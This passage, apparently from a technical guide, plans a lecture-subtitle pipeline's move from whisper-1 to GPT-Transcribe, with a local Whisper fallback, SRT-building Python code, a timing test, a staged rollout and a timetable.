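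As a fallback, the company can run Whisper `large-v2` on its own computer, which produces the same kind of file as the current service. Once this works, the February shutdown can no longer stop the subtitles, and the company can take its time over the rest of the work. If viewers are happy with the present quality, it could stop here.

**Change the request.** A request to GPT-Transcribe needs these changes:

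| Old request | New request |
|---|---|
| `model="whisper-1"` | `model="gpt-transcribe"` |
| `response_format="srt"` | `response_format="json"` |
| `language="en"` | `languages` set to `["en"]` |
| `timestamp_granularities` | Remove it and run an aligner |
| Names listed in `prompt` | The same names in `keywords` |

The company then has to write the subtitle file itself. This code takes the aligner's words and starts a new caption when the line gets too long, the speaker pauses or the caption has been on screen for six seconds:

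```python
def clock(seconds):
    ms = round(seconds * 1000)
    hours, ms = divmod(ms, 3_600_000)
    minutes, ms = divmod(ms, 60_000)
    secs, ms = divmod(ms, 1000)
    return f"{hours:02}:{minutes:02}:{secs:02},{ms:03}"
```

def to_srt(words, max_chars=42, max_pause=0.8, max_time=6):
    # words: [(text, start, end), ...], with times in seconds
    captions, current = [], []
    for word in words:
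        if current:
            line = " ".join(w[0] for w in current + [word])
            pause = word[1] - current[-1][2]
            length = word[2] - current[0][1]
            if len(line) > max_chars or pause > max_pause or length > max_time:
                captions.append(current)
                current = []
        current.append(word)
    if current:
        captions.append(current)

    blocks = []
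    for number, caption in enumerate(captions, 1):
        times = f"{clock(caption[0][1])} --> {clock(caption[-1][2])}"
        text = " ".join(w[0] for w in caption)
        blocks.append(f"{number}\n{times}\n{text}\n")
    return "\n".join(blocks)
```

The limits are only starting values. The code also ignores grammar, so it may leave "the" at the end of a caption.

The company can compare the old and new models by sending 20 lectures to both for $12.60, while viewers continue to see the old subtitles. It should check the timing as well as the words. Because `whisper-1`'s own times are not a reliable standard, someone should mark by ear when the speech begins for 100 captions. A reasonable pass mark might be that 95 of them start within a quarter of a second of the marked time and none is more than a second off.

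Switching to a new model name can change the output format without warning, according to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Microsoft's advice on changing language models. Subtitles are vulnerable to this because a player will display a valid file even if its text is wrong. The program should therefore check every file for overlapping captions, captions too brief to read, and a last caption that ends long before the speech does.

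**Move the traffic gradually.** Microsoft's advice includes starting with a small share of real traffic, because tests can miss problems that appear only in use. But a small share can miss them too. If a fault affects one lecture in 20, the chance of seeing it at least once in n lectures is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 5% of the traffic for a week, n is 10 and the chance is only 40%. With 25% for two weeks, n is 100 and the chance is over 99%. A possible timetable is:

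| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December | Install Whisper, build the new version and test 20 lectures |
| 4 January | Send 5% of lectures to GPT-Transcribe |
| 11 January | Send 25% |
| 25 January | Send all of them |
| 9 February | Block `whisper-1` for a day |
| 26 February | OpenAI shuts down `whisper-1` |

The company should move whole lecture courses rather than random lectures, so that students don't see the style change from week to week. It should also decide beforehand what would make it switch back, such as two bad files in a day. Blocking `whisper-1` on 9 February will expose any program the original search missed and leave 17 days to fix it.

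After 26 February the company can't return to `whisper-1`, but the program can fall back on its local copy of Whisper whenever GPT-Transcribe returns an error or the aligner finds a poor match. Running one lecture through the local copy every week will show whether it still works.
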